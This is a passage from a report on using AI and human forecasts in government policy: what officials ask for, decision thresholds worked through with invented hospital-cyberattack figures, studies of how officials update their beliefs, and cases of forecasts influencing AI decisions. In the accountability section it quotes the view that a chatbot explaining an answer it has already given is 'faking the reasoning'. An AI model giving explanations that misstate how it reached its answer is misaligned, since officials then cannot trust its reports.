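According to Nesta, the first interviews showed that users of all technical abilities needed help wording their searches, though the only person it quotes on this point is one of its own analysts. These users had trouble telling the software what they wanted. One former adviser came closer to Newport's account, suggesting that the tool could test a team's assumptions while the team was still defining the problem.

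The pilots are stronger evidence than the interviews because officials used the tool for real work. One research officer at the health department said the tool had saved a lot of time on an urgent request about other countries' policies, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before.

However, Nesta built the tool itself, and it interviewed pilot users who had completed real tasks with it. People who tried it once and gave up may have had different views. Nesta doesn't report how many of the 50 users kept using the tool, or how many asked for each improvement. The pilots show that people had access to the tool and made some use of it, but not that it changed outcomes.

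### Comparing options means predicting their effects

None of the requests Nesta published mentions a probability. But an official who asks which heat pump subsidy would work best in Britain is asking for a prediction. Results from Germany or Canada are evidence, but someone still has to judge how far they would apply in Britain, and that judgment is a causal forecast as defined earlier. Former advisers told Nesta that relating foreign evidence to Britain was among the hardest tasks.

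*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about very advanced AI, argues that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes. Juliette Kayyem, a former senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, described a need for this information in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). She assumes that disasters will happen and judges success by how much harm officials prevent, for example by keeping deaths to 4,000 instead of 100,000. To plan by that standard, an official needs estimates of deaths with and without a given measure.

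The Forecasting Research Institute has also found that clients want to know what a policy would change. Its chief executive described this demand in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, a reply to someone who thought the field received too much money. In the institute's experience, conditional policy forecasts, such as how much various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, are often the most useful. Decision-makers had also told the institute that they especially needed to be able to upload confidential documents. The chief executive adds that policymakers prefer forecasts from the kinds of expert they usually rely on, and that it is hard to cite an ordinary forecasting platform in a government report.

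This account has the same weakness as Newport's, since it names no clients and gives no numbers. Each organisation also reports demand for what it supplies. The Swift Centre says officials need help before the forecasting starts, Nesta says they want evidence on policy options, and the Forecasting Research Institute says they want conditional forecasts. People probably take their problems to whoever seems able to solve them, so requests that an organisation could not yet meet, such as the wish to upload confidential papers, are more convincing.

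Czech officials, who had access to human forecasters, often asked about the distant future and valued the reasoning in the reports they received. Explanations were the only thing nearly all these groups wanted.

### Which requests can current tools meet?

Six requests come up repeatedly, and existing tools meet some of them much better than others.

| Request | Who made it | What exists now | What is missing |
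|---|---|---|---|
| Finding questions | Users of AI forecasting tools, according to Newport | Policy Atlas suggests sub-questions; Metaculus runs workshops | Software that reliably spots issues the team has missed |
| Comparing options | Policy Atlas users; the Forecasting Research Institute's contacts | Policy Atlas for past results; FutureSearch for conditional forecasts | Reliable estimates of how much each option would change |
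| Explanations | Nearly everyone | Reasons and sources from AI forecasters; written reasoning from Metaculus's professionals | Reasons that match the final number |
| Alerts | Some American officials | Weekly updates from AIRO; monthly ones from ViEWS | Dependable alerts on a team's own questions |
| Security | Decision-makers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute | Private sections of Metaculus | A publicly documented AI forecaster cleared to read secret papers |
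| A source officials can cite | At least one American interviewee; the Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panels such as LEAP; Policy Atlas's links to original studies | Agreed rules for citing an AI's probability |

A language model can write as many pages of reasoning as anyone wants, but that reasoning may not support the AI forecaster's final number. In the hypothetical hospital example, the AIA Forecaster's final correction moved the forecast from 18% to 7%. All the written reasons would still support something near 18%, which would puzzle an official who read them carefully. The developer could fix this by showing both numbers and explaining the correction.

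Officials may also need to know why forecasters disagree. According to the review of forecasts about advanced AI, decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. More research might settle a dispute over how many hospitals have old software, but it would not settle one over how much money a saved life is worth.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a dashboard that would show officials how forecasts had changed and what was causing disagreement. A computer can easily rerun the same question every Monday and send an alert when the forecast changes, but AI forecasts change a little even when nothing has happened. The ten invented forecasts for the hospital question, which ranged from 12 to 40%, had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. An average of ten such forecasts would vary by about 2.4 points from one set to the next, and the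 difference between two weekly averages would vary by about 3.4.

Suppose the team watches fifty questions that all behave like this one, and asks for an alert whenever a forecast moves by more than 7 points. Chance alone would trigger an alert about 4% of the time, so the team would get roughly two false alarms every Monday. It could raise the threshold or pay for more runs, but a higher threshold would delay some real warnings. The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If they share news sources, one misleading article could set off several alerts at once.

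Security is probably the hardest request for outside suppliers to meet. A private section on Metaculus hides a question from the public, but an official would still need permission to put secret papers there. A department could run an AI forecaster on its own secure computers, but it would need a safe way to search the open internet. The AIA Forecaster did very badly on current events without search.

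Officials who want to cite an AI forecaster could run into the same kind of rules that made the classified American market awkward to cite. If the forecaster lists its sources, officials can cite those, but the sources support the facts in the rationale, not a forecast of 18% rather than 30%. To justify the number to a sceptical reader, an official would have to point to the system's record on similar questions, if it had one.

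### From one loose question to several precise ones

*Design sketches* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes a tool that would help users write forecasting questions. A user would type a loose question such as "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" The software would generate several precise versions, choose a few, perhaps with the user's help, and forecast each one. It would then summarise the answers and explain how they might differ from what the user had in mind. It could also suggest related questions and warn the user about subjects on which its record was weak.

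The hospital team might ask how exposed hospitals will be to AI-assisted cyberattacks next year. The tool could return something like this, with invented forecasts:

| Precise question | Forecast | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Will an attack on a hospital trust's own systems force it to cancel at least 1,000 appointments? | 20% | Attacks on suppliers |
| Will an attack on a supplier force hospitals to cancel at least 1,000 appointments? | 30% | Theft of patient records |
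| Will a government body confirm that criminals used AI in either kind of attack? | 6% | Uses of AI that nobody confirms |

An official who saw only the last row might conclude there was little to worry about, but the first two rows show that the risk is considerable. The team may also notice for the first time that suppliers are the greater danger. If so, the tool would have given the kind of help Newport's builders say people want.

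The team would still need to combine the answers with care, because both attacks could happen. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is 44% (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), not the 50% they would get by adding 20% and 30%. If the same criminal groups are behind both, the attacks will tend to happen in the same years, and that chance could fall as low as 30%. A good tool would forecast the combined event directly and check that the result was consistent with the separate forecasts.

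Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible, since language models can suggest precise questions, gather evidence and estimate probabilities. It is less confident about the systems' explanations and their ability to detect questions unlike any they have encountered. It also suggests building a separate tool to find ways a precise question fails to capture what the user meant. This could be very useful, because a busy reader would struggle to notice that a confident answer addresses a slightly wrong question.

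Forethought's second design would automate scenario planning. A user would describe a situation and a proposed action. Language models would play the people and organisations involved, while another model, the "game master", would generate the consequences of their choices. After hundreds of runs, the software would report how often each outcome occurred and which moments most affected the result. Forethought admits that this would be harder to trust, because nobody can check scenarios for 2030 until that year, and a biased game master would distort every run. An official could easily mistake the frequency of an outcome in the simulation for its probability in the real world.

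Forethought also points out that a tool can be good for an organisation and still fail if no individual there gains by adopting it, because somebody has to spend money and risk their reputation. Samotin and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that crowd forecasting needed a senior champion.

### Can a forecaster decide what matters?

Some critics of forecasting think that even a well-designed tool of this kind would arrive too late, after officials have formed their view of the problem. In the critics' view, every decision rests on a prediction. An official who orders security audits expects them to work, and bases that expectation on a mental picture of who might attack, what the attackers want and what the department can control. That picture also determines which questions seem worth asking. A forecasting tool only answers the questions it is given, so its forecasts can be extremely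 accurate and leave the picture unchanged. If a team has never thought about suppliers, excellent forecasts about hospital trusts will not prompt it to.

The critics also argue that a forecast's relevance depends on who is asking. The chance that an AI company will release a new model by July is the same for everyone, but it matters to a hospital security team only if the model helps attackers before hospitals can install fixes, and it may not matter to a trade official at all. A public list of forecasts will therefore contain little that any particular official needs. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees described the forecasts they had seen as "interesting, but not immediately relevant". The critics conclude that officials should build their own picture of what might happen, as they do in scenario workshops, and use forecasts to test parts of it.

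This explains the disappointing history of forecasting platforms fairly well, but it does not show that AI forecasters must fail in the same way. Writing questions for a particular policy team used to take skilled people a long time. The Czech project, for example, produced 54 questions after meetings and workshops with each partner. AI can now write thousands. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses AI both to write questions and to determine the answers later. It also has an AI forecaster break a question into smaller ones and forecast those before answering the main one. A similar process could help a policy team by showing it parts of a problem it hadn't considered, because recognising an important risk on a list is easier than thinking of it unaided.

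The software would also have to put the most useful questions at the top. The paper's questions are for testing AI systems, and an excellent test question can be useless to a ministry. Reading 500 questions at 20 seconds each would take nearly three hours, and a team that can't spare a day for a scenario workshop may not have that time either.

It could do so by estimating how much money each answer would save. Take the hospital team's precaution, which costs £2 million and would prevent a loss of £40 million, so that it is worth buying once the risk passes 5%. Suppose the team now puts the risk at 4% and plans to do nothing. (The figures below are invented too.)

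- **Question A** asks whether a certain criminal group will start selling a new hacking tool by March. There is a 25% chance that it will, and the risk would then be 10%. Otherwise the risk would be 2%.
- **Question B** asks whether parliament will debate hospital security by March. There is a 50% chance that it will, and the risk would then be 3.5%. Otherwise it would be 4.5%.

If the answer to A is yes, the team should buy the precaution, which would save it £2 million on average (10% × £40 million − £2 million). There is a 25% chance of a yes, so learning the answer to A is worth about £500,000 if the team can wait until March. The answer to B is worth nothing, because the risk stays below 5% and the team would do the same thing either way, though a list ordered by newsworthiness might well put B first.

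AI can do this arithmetic for hundreds of questions, so the critics are wrong if they mean that software can't help decide what is relevant. But the ranking depends on what the department could do, how much that would cost and how bad the loss would be. If the loss were £400 million instead of £40 million, the precaution would be worth buying at any risk above 0.5%. The team should then buy it whatever the answer to A, so that answer would be worth no more than the answer to B. An AI might find the size of the loss in published accounts, but for many policies the estimate exists only inside the department, or nobody has made one.

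## What happens to a forecast between the analyst and the minister?

A forecast passes through several people on its way to a minister, and any of them can drop the number, reword it or decide that it changes nothing. If the number does reach the minister, it affects the decision only when it moves the estimated risk past the point where a different option becomes better. In experiments, officials revised their beliefs when researchers gave them evidence. But when American cities tested new policies, the strength of the results had little to do with whether the cities kept those policies.

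### Eight stages

James Newport divides an issue's path through central government into eight stages in the Swift Centre's account of its 2026 policy-writing competition. The table's last column adds what a forecast could do for the hypothetical hospital team at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Possible use of a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Someone notices an issue | Pick out a risk that has jumped |
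| Oxygen | Researchers, campaigners and companies publicise it | Give them a figure to quote |
| Monitoring | Officials follow it and discuss whether to escalate | Track whether the risk is rising |
| Escalation | Officials write to senior leaders | Justify taking up their time |
| Steer | Leaders decide to ignore it, monitor it or ask for options | Help them choose among the three |
| Advice | Officials write options and a recommendation | Estimate the risk under each option |
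| Decision | The leader chooses | Show whether the risk is high enough to act |
| Implementation | Officials draft a law, build a business case or consult the public | Estimate delays and costs |

To escalate the issue, the team needs a forecast of how likely an attack is. When it later advises on options, it needs to know how much each option would reduce that likelihood, which is a causal forecast and much harder to get right. The first forecast may also be months out of date by the time the minister decides.

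People can also lose details when they rewrite a forecast for the next reader. An analyst might estimate a 5% chance that a cyberattack on a hospital trust's own systems will force the trust to cancel at least 1,000 appointments in 2027. A colleague shortens this to "a 5% chance of a serious cyberattack", and a senior official changes it to "a serious cyberattack is unlikely". Each version is defensible, but the minister can no longer tell that the estimate leaves out attacks on suppliers, or that the risk might still justify a precaution.

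Newport thinks most policy work on AI safety stops at the first two stages, and reports more success from going straight to advice or implementation with a finished submission or draft law. This avoids the handovers and suits an official who, in Newport's description, has 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

The eight stages are one practitioner's sketch, and real decisions can skip most of them. Laura Gilbert, a former director of data science at 10 Downing Street, recalls in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) having more than once watched four men from the same school make a policy there overnight, over pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning. An AI forecaster could have answered in time, but only if someone in the room had asked. Gilbert blames almost all such failures on nobody asking the questions that would have exposed the flaws.

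### Why percentages disappear

In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, Newport expects that senior officials and private office staff, who clear submissions, would send back a raw percentage as too technical. Newport worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly, and thinks a minister who did get a probability probably wouldn't know what to do with it.

This is one former official's impression, not a count of the percentages officials remove. Research on national security offers some independent support. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note that people often defend vague estimates on the grounds that precise ones could bias analysts or decision-makers. An earlier draft of their study, *Behavioral Consequences of Quantifying Probability Assessments* (2015), describes guidelines that tell analysts to express probability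 in words. But most of the American officials Ciocca and colleagues interviewed wanted percentages, so clearance may sometimes remove a number the reader would have liked.

An official may have a good reason to remove a percentage from a forecast. A minister who reads only that an attack has a 5% chance of happening doesn't learn whether 5% is high or what to do about it. Readers also have little time. A British government analyst points out in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* that producing papers in seconds with AI would not give people more time to read them.

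Submissions contain other numbers, such as costs and expected benefits, so the problem can't just be that ministers dislike figures. Gilbert cites a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service, launched in 2014, for which the Ministry of Justice forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The ministry went ahead quickly and without a pilot. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did reoffend committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. Forecasts in pounds may reach ministers more easily because officials see so many of them, or this one may have done so because it supported what the ministry already wanted to do.

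When officials convert a percentage into words, the words they choose can affect how well readers understand the forecast. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales of probability words from evidence about what people take each term to mean. Readers understood these better than the scales that the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence were using. But any scale of words loses detail. If one phrase covers everything up to 5%, a minister will read the same phrase for a 1% risk as for a 5% risk, and that difference can decide whether a cheap precaution is worth buying.

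Experts may also reject a forecast because they trust their own judgment more. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026), a report on a talk Gilbert gave in 2025, describes policy experts dismissing her data models. She concluded that expert decisions often rest on personal confidence instead of accuracy. In Grill's podcast interview, *From Particle Physics to Parliament*, Gilbert recalls arriving in Downing Street in September 2020 and trying to work out why people didn't use evidence more. Neither account explains what the models predicted, what the experts objected to or who turned out to be right, so the experts may have had good reasons to dismiss the models.

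Her point about confidence has better evidence. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The questions covered the present and the future, including whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a certain date. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and were especially prone to believing false claims. *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), a summary from Dartmouth, Friedman's university, adds that the bias was consistent among civilians and military staff, and among Americans and others. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Without such training, an overconfident official is likely to give too little weight to any forecast that disagrees with their own view, whether it comes from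 a person or a machine.

### When can a forecast change a choice?

The hospital team's 5% trigger in earlier examples follows from a general rule. Suppose the team can also keep offline copies of its appointment records for £800,000 a year, and that the copies would avert £40 million of losses if an attack happened. (These figures are invented.) Let *p* be the chance of an attack that year, *C* the cost of the safeguard and *L* the loss it would avert. If the team buys the copies, it pays *C* for certain. If it doesn't, it loses an extra *p* × *L* on average. It should therefore buy them when

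*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*

Here *C* / *L* is 0.8/40, so the copies are worth buying once the chance of an attack exceeds 2%.

| Chance of an attack | Average loss averted | Cost of the copies | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £0.4 million | £0.8 million | No |
| 5% | £2.0 million | £0.8 million | Yes |
| 20% | £8.0 million | £0.8 million | Yes |
| 22% | £8.8 million | £0.8 million | Yes |

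If a new forecast raises the estimate from 1% to 5%, the team changes its decision and gains £1.2 million on average, provided the new figure is right. If it raises the estimate from 20% to 22%, the team buys the copies either way, so the forecast is worth nothing for this decision.

Newport writes that among decision-makers "no one is fighting over single digit percentages". That is reasonable for a forecast of 20%, but wrong for one near a low threshold for action. For example, the AIA Forecaster's final correction would turn a forecast of 5% into 0.6%, which would reverse a team's decision if its threshold were between the two.

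The threshold also depends on how well the safeguard works. If the copies would avert only half the loss, *L* falls to £20 million and the threshold rises to 4%. A forecast of 3% would justify buying the copies if they averted the whole loss, but not if they averted half. In that case, the team would learn more by testing the copies than by refining the forecast. A forecast of 10% would justify buying them under either assumption.

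When a team can afford only one of two safeguards, small changes in a forecast can matter even at higher probabilities. Suppose the safeguards cost the same and each averts a £40 million loss, but the first risk stands at 20% and the second at 21%. If the first risk then rises to 22%, the team should switch from the second safeguard to the first, for an average gain of 1% of £40 million, or £400,000.

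The rule treats a £40 million loss as 50 times as bad as an £800,000 cost, but a minister may weigh them differently. A minister who would have to resign after a successful attack might want the copies at a risk of 1%, while one who is cutting other services might refuse them at 5%. Officials can leave this judgment to the minister by writing the threshold beside the forecast: "The copies are worth buying if you think the risk is above 1 in 50. Our estimate is 1 in 20." They could also compare £2 million of expected losses with the £800,000 cost, which might get through clearance more easily than a bare percentage.

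### Do officials change their minds?

Several experiments have tested what officials do with new evidence. Most used the results of policy studies rather than forecasts, but in both cases officials have to decide how much to rely on someone else's estimate instead of their own hunch.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments in Brazil. In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would help children in their own area. The researchers then offered each official the result of one real trial from another country. Officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth an average of about $36 to see it. On average, those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and by more if the trial was large, though its size probably influenced them less than it should have. About a quarter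 did not change their estimates.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, also measured how certain people were. They surveyed 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, of whom 21% were policymakers and the rest were researchers or staff of development agencies. Each participant spread probability over the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results from two more studies and spread the probability again. The researchers described each change of mind like this:

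new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (new result − old estimate)

A participant who ignored the new result has a *k* of 0, and one who adopted it completely has a *k* of 1. Someone who expected enrolment to rise by 3 percentage points, saw a result of 5 and revised their estimate to 4 has a *k* of 0.5.

Participants tended to have a higher *k* when the result was better than they expected. They also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six typical studies, someone with these biases would expect a rise of 4.5 points, while an ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The biased person's range of uncertainty would also be 31% too narrow. The policymakers were no more biased than the researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain, despite knowing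 less about the programmes.

These results are noisy. Only 55% of the *k* values fell between 0 and 1, and among those the preference for good news was too small to be statistically significant. Hjort and colleagues found little evidence of such a preference in Brazil. Good news is also hard to define in a forecast of a threat. A minister would welcome a low risk of cyberattacks, but an official who wants a bigger security budget might not.

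Vivalt and Coville's participants came closer to ideal reasoning when shown a study's sample size than when shown the equivalent confidence interval. An official might therefore make better use of "5%, based on 40 similar cases" than "5%, with a range of 1 to 17%". However, the researchers did not test this on forecasts of events, and an AI forecaster's number rarely comes from a simple count of cases.

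### Do they change what they do?

In their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors attending a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session. A presenter described trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent the letters by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised it by about 4 points.

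This is good evidence that information can change policy, because the researchers chose the mayors at random and measured what their municipalities did. But some mayors may have acted because the session drew their attention to unpaid taxes, whatever they thought of the evidence. Reminder letters are also cheap and simple, and Brazilian mayors have considerable power to order them. A forecast that hospitals face a 5% risk has a less obvious next step.

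*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) studied 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their letters and emails between 2015 and 2019. The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services, had helped run the trials. One compared a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines with the usual one. Starting in 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it had adopted the new version. Cities had done so after only 27% of the trials.

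The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those with a negative measured effect. It mattered much more whether the city was sending a similar message before the trial. If it was, it adopted the new version 67% of the time (14 of 21 trials), and if not, 12% of the time (6 of 52). DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia, because rewording an existing letter is easier than organising a new one. When they asked academics and behavioural specialists to predict this gap of 55 percentage points, the average answer was 11.

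Forgetting does not seem to explain it. City staff who said they remembered a trial's results recalled them correctly in 14 of 15 cases. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes.

If forecasts work the same way, the hospital team should add its probability to a risk report that managers already discuss every month, instead of starting a separate forecasting bulletin. The American officials who wanted forecasts in briefings they already read were asking for something similar. The comparison is limited because nobody assigned the existing letters at random, although the gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. A city also loses little by ignoring a better letter, whereas a department might take evidence about an attack on hospitals more seriously.

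### What numbers do to security officials

In the survey experiments closest to the problem of clearance, Friedman and colleagues gave national security professionals either numerical probabilities or vaguer estimates. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and keener to gather more information. This should partly reassure officials who fear that a precise number will make a minister reckless. But caution can also do harm. If the risk to hospitals is already 5%, a minister who waits to learn more leaves them without the offline copies in the meantime.

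When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. It therefore makes more sense to give the minister a number from a forecaster with a good record than to ask everyone who clears the paper for one. These experiments are more relevant to AI forecasts than the trials of letters are, because participants had to judge uncertain threats. But they were surveys, and participants faced no consequences for bad answers.

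None of these experiments gave officials advice from an AI, so they can't show whether officials would rely too much on an AI forecaster. An official could reject a good forecast because it came from a machine, as Gilbert's experts may have done with her models, or accept a bad one because it came with a precise number and 212 sources. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) warns that language models write so fluently and confidently that their errors can be hard to detect. Officials who depend on the models may also gradually lose the skills to find those errors. These warnings are reasonable, but the paper reports no experiment.

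For the hospital team, over-reliance would mean accepting a forecast of 18% without noticing that the software had counted attacks on suppliers, which the resolution criteria exclude. A department could measure this by planting such errors in some practice forecasts and counting how many its officials catch. The other forecasts would need to be sound, because otherwise an official who rejected every forecast would get a perfect score.

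### Four ways to build forecasts into policy

Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, an article for fp21, sets out four models for using forecasts in foreign policy.

| Model | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Officials can consult many forecasts if they wish | Needs no change in how they work | They may use only the forecasts that support their views |
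| Early warning | Forecasters watch for one kind of danger, such as mass killings | Fits the responsibilities of existing offices | Officials take no part in the forecasts; covers few issues |
| Policy evaluation | Forecasters estimate how likely each option is to succeed | Makes officials define success and learn from results | Slower and more expensive; may draw forecasters into political fights |
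| Decision-making | Officials turn every factual claim behind a policy into a forecasting question | Focuses attention on whether policies work | Needs a great deal of staff time and a reorganised department |

Spokojny doubts that the analytical model does much good, and the history of the American forecasting platforms supports that doubt. Early warning has lasted longer, but it often hasn't led to the early action it was meant to prompt.

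Policy evaluation comes closest to what a minister needs at the advice stage. It relies on conditional forecasts, and Spokojny acknowledges that nobody has rigorously studied how well these work. As described earlier, they can also make a helpful policy look harmful.

To illustrate the decision-making model, Spokojny breaks a plan to send American weapons to Ukraine into six steps. The United States has to deliver the weapons, Ukrainians have to learn to use them, enough weapons have to reach the battlefield, the weapons have to make Ukrainian forces more effective, that improvement has to undermine Russia's strategy, and Ukraine has to win the war. Forecasters would estimate the probability of each step. If each has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance. Officials who are confident about every step could easily be too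 confident about the plan.

Spokojny thought this model would need too many resources to be viable for the foreseeable future. AI has weakened that objection, since forecasting six steps for each of three options would cost $144 at the price Alexander paid. But officials would still have to state a goal that somebody could check. Gilbert has seen policymakers instead choose effects so distant or diluted that nobody could tell whether a policy had worked until the people responsible had moved on.

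### Five forecasts and 29 draft papers

In February 2026 the Swift Centre launched a competition to turn forecasts about AI into advice for a government minister. Its professional forecasters supplied five forecasts for the next 18 to 24 months, with detailed reasons. They covered the abilities of AI agents, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible AI market bubble, autonomous weapons, and biological threats involving language models. Each participant chose one forecast, explained any disagreement with it, and filled in a short template modelled on real submissions to ministers, with up to three options and a recommendation.

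Newport designed the competition around the idea that every policy rests on two predictions, one about what the future will be like and one about how the policy will change it. Newport complains that policy reports rarely state either. The five forecasts covered only the first, so participants had to predict the effects of policies themselves, which is harder and matters more when choosing between options.

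The competition produced 29 papers, which the centre published on an open dashboard. Judges with experience in fields such as energy, national security and AI policy graded them. The centre highlighted four, including one on India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips and one on British policy towards autonomous weapons. It planned to help get the best papers to decision-makers, but does not appear to have reported whether any decision-maker used one.

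The papers show that people outside government can write advice based on a forecast, but not that the forecasts improved the advice, because nobody wrote a paper without a forecast for comparison. The competition was open to newcomers looking for experience, and they were not working on a live decision. An official who wanted to use one of the papers would still have to get it through clearance.

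### Who answers for an AI's number?

If the hospital team spends £800,000 on the offline copies because an AI put the risk of an attack at 5%, there will probably be no attack, and somebody may ask why it spent the money. If the AI puts the risk at 1%, the team does nothing and an attack follows, somebody will ask why it trusted the software. Neither outcome proves the decision was wrong. A fair review would look at what the team knew at the time, whether it asked the right question, and whether it compared the answer with a sensible threshold.

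Fourie and colleagues argue that a named person should be responsible for each decision that a language model contributes to, and should not be able to pass that responsibility to the model. In the hospital case, the analyst could be responsible for wording the question and checking the sources, the head of the team for the estimates of cost and loss, and the minister for the choice. Any of them would find it harder to defend a forecast of 5% rather than 3%, because the number comes from software that a company probably built and runs.

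The AI's written reasons for a forecast may not help much, because they aren't a reliable account of how the software reached the number. In the interview with Grill, Gilbert says that a chatbot asked to explain an answer it has already given is "faking the reasoning". The explanation can still suggest points for an official to check.

The team can at least record each forecast's exact question, date, software version, probability before and after any final correction, and main sources, along with the name of the official who accepted it. The version matters because the same question could get a different answer if the supplier updates its model. Fourie and colleagues also want officials to disclose how they used a language model, in more detail when it affected the substance of a policy and not just the wording.

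Secrecy has caused trouble before. Pignataro's report on Gilbert's talk cites the algorithm Britain used to grade exams in 2020, which led to street protests and criticism that the government had not been open about the model's limitations or how to appeal. A national forecast of cyberattacks is less sensitive because it does not assess individuals. But if a department used such forecasts to decide which hospitals received security money, a hospital that lost out would have good reason to demand the forecast and a chance to challenge it.

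Good records may also make officials less willing to ask for forecasts. If a minister rejected the copies after reading a forecast of 5%, and an attack followed, the recorded forecast would be embarrassing. Intelligence managers may have disliked the classified American market for a similar reason. A department could reduce this fear by agreeing the threshold in advance, so that a minister who followed it could explain the decision whatever happened. That explanation might satisfy an inquiry, but it would be little help to the minister immediately after an attack.

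## Have forecasts changed decisions about AI?

The best-documented case of a forecast helping to change a decision about AI involved a philanthropic funder, not a government. Forecasters say they have also influenced AI companies and security officials, but they keep most of the details confidential. US Vice President JD Vance appears to have read *AI 2027*, the scenario described earlier, but nobody has shown that it led to any policy. When members of Congress proposed new controls on AI in 2026, press reports linked their concern mainly to hacking incidents and warnings from researchers.

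The table places each case on the five-step ladder from access to changed outcomes, going only by evidence that outsiders can check.

| Case | Highest step with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute and AI companies' safety policies | None beyond the institute's own account |
| Forecasting Research Institute and US and British agencies | None beyond the institute's own account |
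| Forecasts cited in the International AI Safety Report | Use, by the report's writers |
| A 2022 tournament and a $25 million funding call | Changed decision, in part |
| Swift Centre forecasts for Google DeepMind | Use |
| Swift Centre advice to a British minister's team | None beyond the centre's own account |
| *AI 2027* in Washington | Access, with one senior official who says he read it |
| Bills in Congress, 2026 | None |

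### Claims that outsiders can't check

The Forecasting Research Institute makes the largest claims. In the reply to a critic mentioned earlier, its chief executive wrote in spring 2026 that the institute's work had informed decisions about capability scaling policies at the companies building the most advanced AI. These policies are a company's own rules about which safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. According to the reply, the institute had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at British and American agencies, and it was in contact with the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's technology department.

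The secrecy is believable, since a company has little reason to publish the advice it took on a draft policy. But "informed" could mean that a company tightened a rule because of a forecast, or that somebody there read one and changed nothing. The chief executive is a little more specific about the security officials, but describes their interest rather than any use of forecasts. They became interested when ForecastBench suggested that AI could catch up with top human forecasters in about a year if trends continued. The institute reported likely parity that July, so the forecast was a good one.

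The institute shows its confidential cases to its funders and asks them to judge the value. This is better than no check, although a funder that has already paid for the work may be inclined to think well of it. For everyone else, the institute points to citations, which it has set targets for increasing. Its forecasts appear in the International AI Safety Report, a review of research written for governments, and in reports from RAND. A citation shows that a report's writers found a forecast useful, but not that a minister read about it, so citations could rise without any decision changing.

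The Swift Centre said in the same debate that it had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy. It also said that one of its staff was about to start a secondment with an influential decision-making committee. It did not name the minister or the committee. Most of its income comes from clients who want forecasts for their own decisions. This is some evidence that they find the forecasts useful, but people also pay for advice that confirms what they already intended to do.

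Some of the centre's work for AI companies is public. In 2024 Google DeepMind published a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and had Swift Centre forecasters estimate when AI models would first score highly on them. Such forecasts could give a company a rough timetable for preparing its safeguards. It is not public whether they led Google DeepMind to prepare any safeguards sooner.

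### A tournament and a $25 million funding call

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast the chances of various catastrophes and debated their disagreements. According to Longterm Wiki's online reference page *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%.

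The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, took an interest in a different finding. People who disagreed about the danger of AI had roughly agreed about how fast it would improve on existing benchmarks (tests such as sets of mathematics problems). Future scores would therefore do little to settle the argument.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 50% chance that AI agents will soon be able to do most professional work, and a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance. Both expect AI to score highly on the existing tests whether or not this happens. When the high scores arrive, neither has a reason to change their mind. Now suppose someone builds a harder test, made up of long tasks from real jobs. Both experts agree that AI would have an 80% chance of a high score if it is about to transform professional work, but only a 5% chance if it isn't.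 By Bayes' rule, a high score should then move the sceptic from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

A low score should lower the worried expert's estimate from 50% to about 17%. The harder test is useful because the two sides expect different results from it.

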